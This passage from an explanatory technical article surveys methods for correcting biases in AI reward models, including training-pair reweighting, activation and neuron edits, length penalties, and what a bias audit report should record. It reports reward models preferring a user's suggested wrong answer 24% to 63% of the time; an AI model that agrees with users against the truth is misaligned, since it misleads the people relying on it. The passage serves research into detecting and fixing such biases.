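A developer can also change how much each pair counts without changing any labels. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) does this using RM-Bench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers written in plainer and more elaborate styles. The correct answer is more elaborate in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in Hard pairs. A reward model that ignores style should do about equally well on all three.

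They sample many slightly different versions of the trained reward model and estimate how each training pair $j$ influences the loss $\phi_i$ on each benchmark split $i$:

$$\chi_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big],$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on that pair and $L$ is the average training loss. If versions that do unusually well on a pair also tend to do well on Hard questions, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The method solves for the weights that would improve Hard performance at the expense of Easy performance, then trains the reward model again.

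On a 9-billion-parameter model, Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy barely changed. The method chooses its weights using RM-Bench losses, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, and accuracy there fell by 1.4 points. Performance also fell sharply on prompts that sound sensitive but that the model should answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by removing them. This would be difficult with a method that doesn't assign a weight to each pair.

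### Correcting the score without retraining

Other methods leave the reward model's parameters alone and intervene while it scores a response. Fein and colleagues take the model's internal activations for responses with and without an attribute, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to a direction $p$ of length one. They then remove that direction from the activation $h$ of every response:

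$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p,$$

with $\alpha = 1$ for complete removal. This reduced biases related to length and hedging, and for some models a bias toward answers in certain positions. The result for hedging comes close to their written rule. After the correction, each reward model preferred the direct answer on questions it ranked correctly and the hedged answer on those it got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before and after the hedging correction, and 69.3% after the length correction.

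The strength of the removal needs tuning for each model. A related test measured how well a reward model's preference for stated confidence tracked whether the model could identify the correct answer. Complete removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another.

This treatment didn't work well on the reward models' tendency to agree with the user. On questions they could answer correctly by themselves, the models preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other harm. Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular models' writing styles as resistant to the treatment, because it is entangled with the content of the responses.

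In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 500 pairs of responses that differed only in Markdown formatting and found the ten sparse autoencoder features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. Setting those features to zero raised Hard accuracy on RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models and preserved overall performance.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons instead. They find the neurons most correlated with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt, and fix them at their median values. They compare this with two corrections that use only length: a fixed penalty per character, and a regression that estimates how the reward varies with length and subtracts that part. These are the RM-Bench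 accuracies for FsfairX:

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Neuron edit | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| Penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| Length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

The neuron edit did almost nothing here, though it raised Hard accuracy by 1.9 points on another reward model. The regression has the highest Hard accuracy, but it has reversed the bias, which the Hard score alone doesn't show. The model now does much better when the correct answer is the plainer one.

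The verdict about length affects the results of training. Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on preferences labeled by the second reward model. With the character penalty, Llama's answers were 28% shorter than with uncorrected labels. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 47% to 40%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 38% to 44%. With the neuron edit, answers stayed about the same length, the win rate rose to 50%, and the length-adjusted win rate rose to 42%.

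After any remedy, the investigator should repeat the rewrites on new prompts and test closely related attributes, in case the remedy has replaced one unwanted preference with another.

### What an audit report should state

Each finding needs enough detail for a reader to dispute it. This is how an entry might look for one of the weaker findings in the Skywork audit:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Affirm that maintaining vigilance and awareness demonstrates responsible skepticism" |
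| Data | Previously unseen synthetic prompts, written by a language model, that ask for affirmation of a conspiracy theory; responses from six open models |
| Hypotheses tried | 320 on this topic and 6,400 over all 20 topics; 17 reached the final test |
| Effect, with 95% interval | 0.24 ± 0.22, 1.05 ± 0.25 and 0.39 ± 0.21 points, by rewriter |
| Rewrite evidence | GPT-5-mini found the attribute in 99.9% of edited responses, but also in 33.1% of the originals |
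| Verdict | A bias, according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which preferred the edited version 22%, 36% and 9% of the time; the researchers also screened the candidates by hand |
| Human ratings | None |
| Presence in a trained policy | Not measured |

The blank entries at the bottom matter as much as the numbers, because a developer who saw them would know to collect ratings and check the current policy before paying for retraining.

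The report should also list attributes that raised the reward but that the judge favored or showed no clear preference on, such as the phrase "Hope this helps!". A developer with a different judge or a stricter policy can then reassess these, and may classify them differently, without having to repeat the search.
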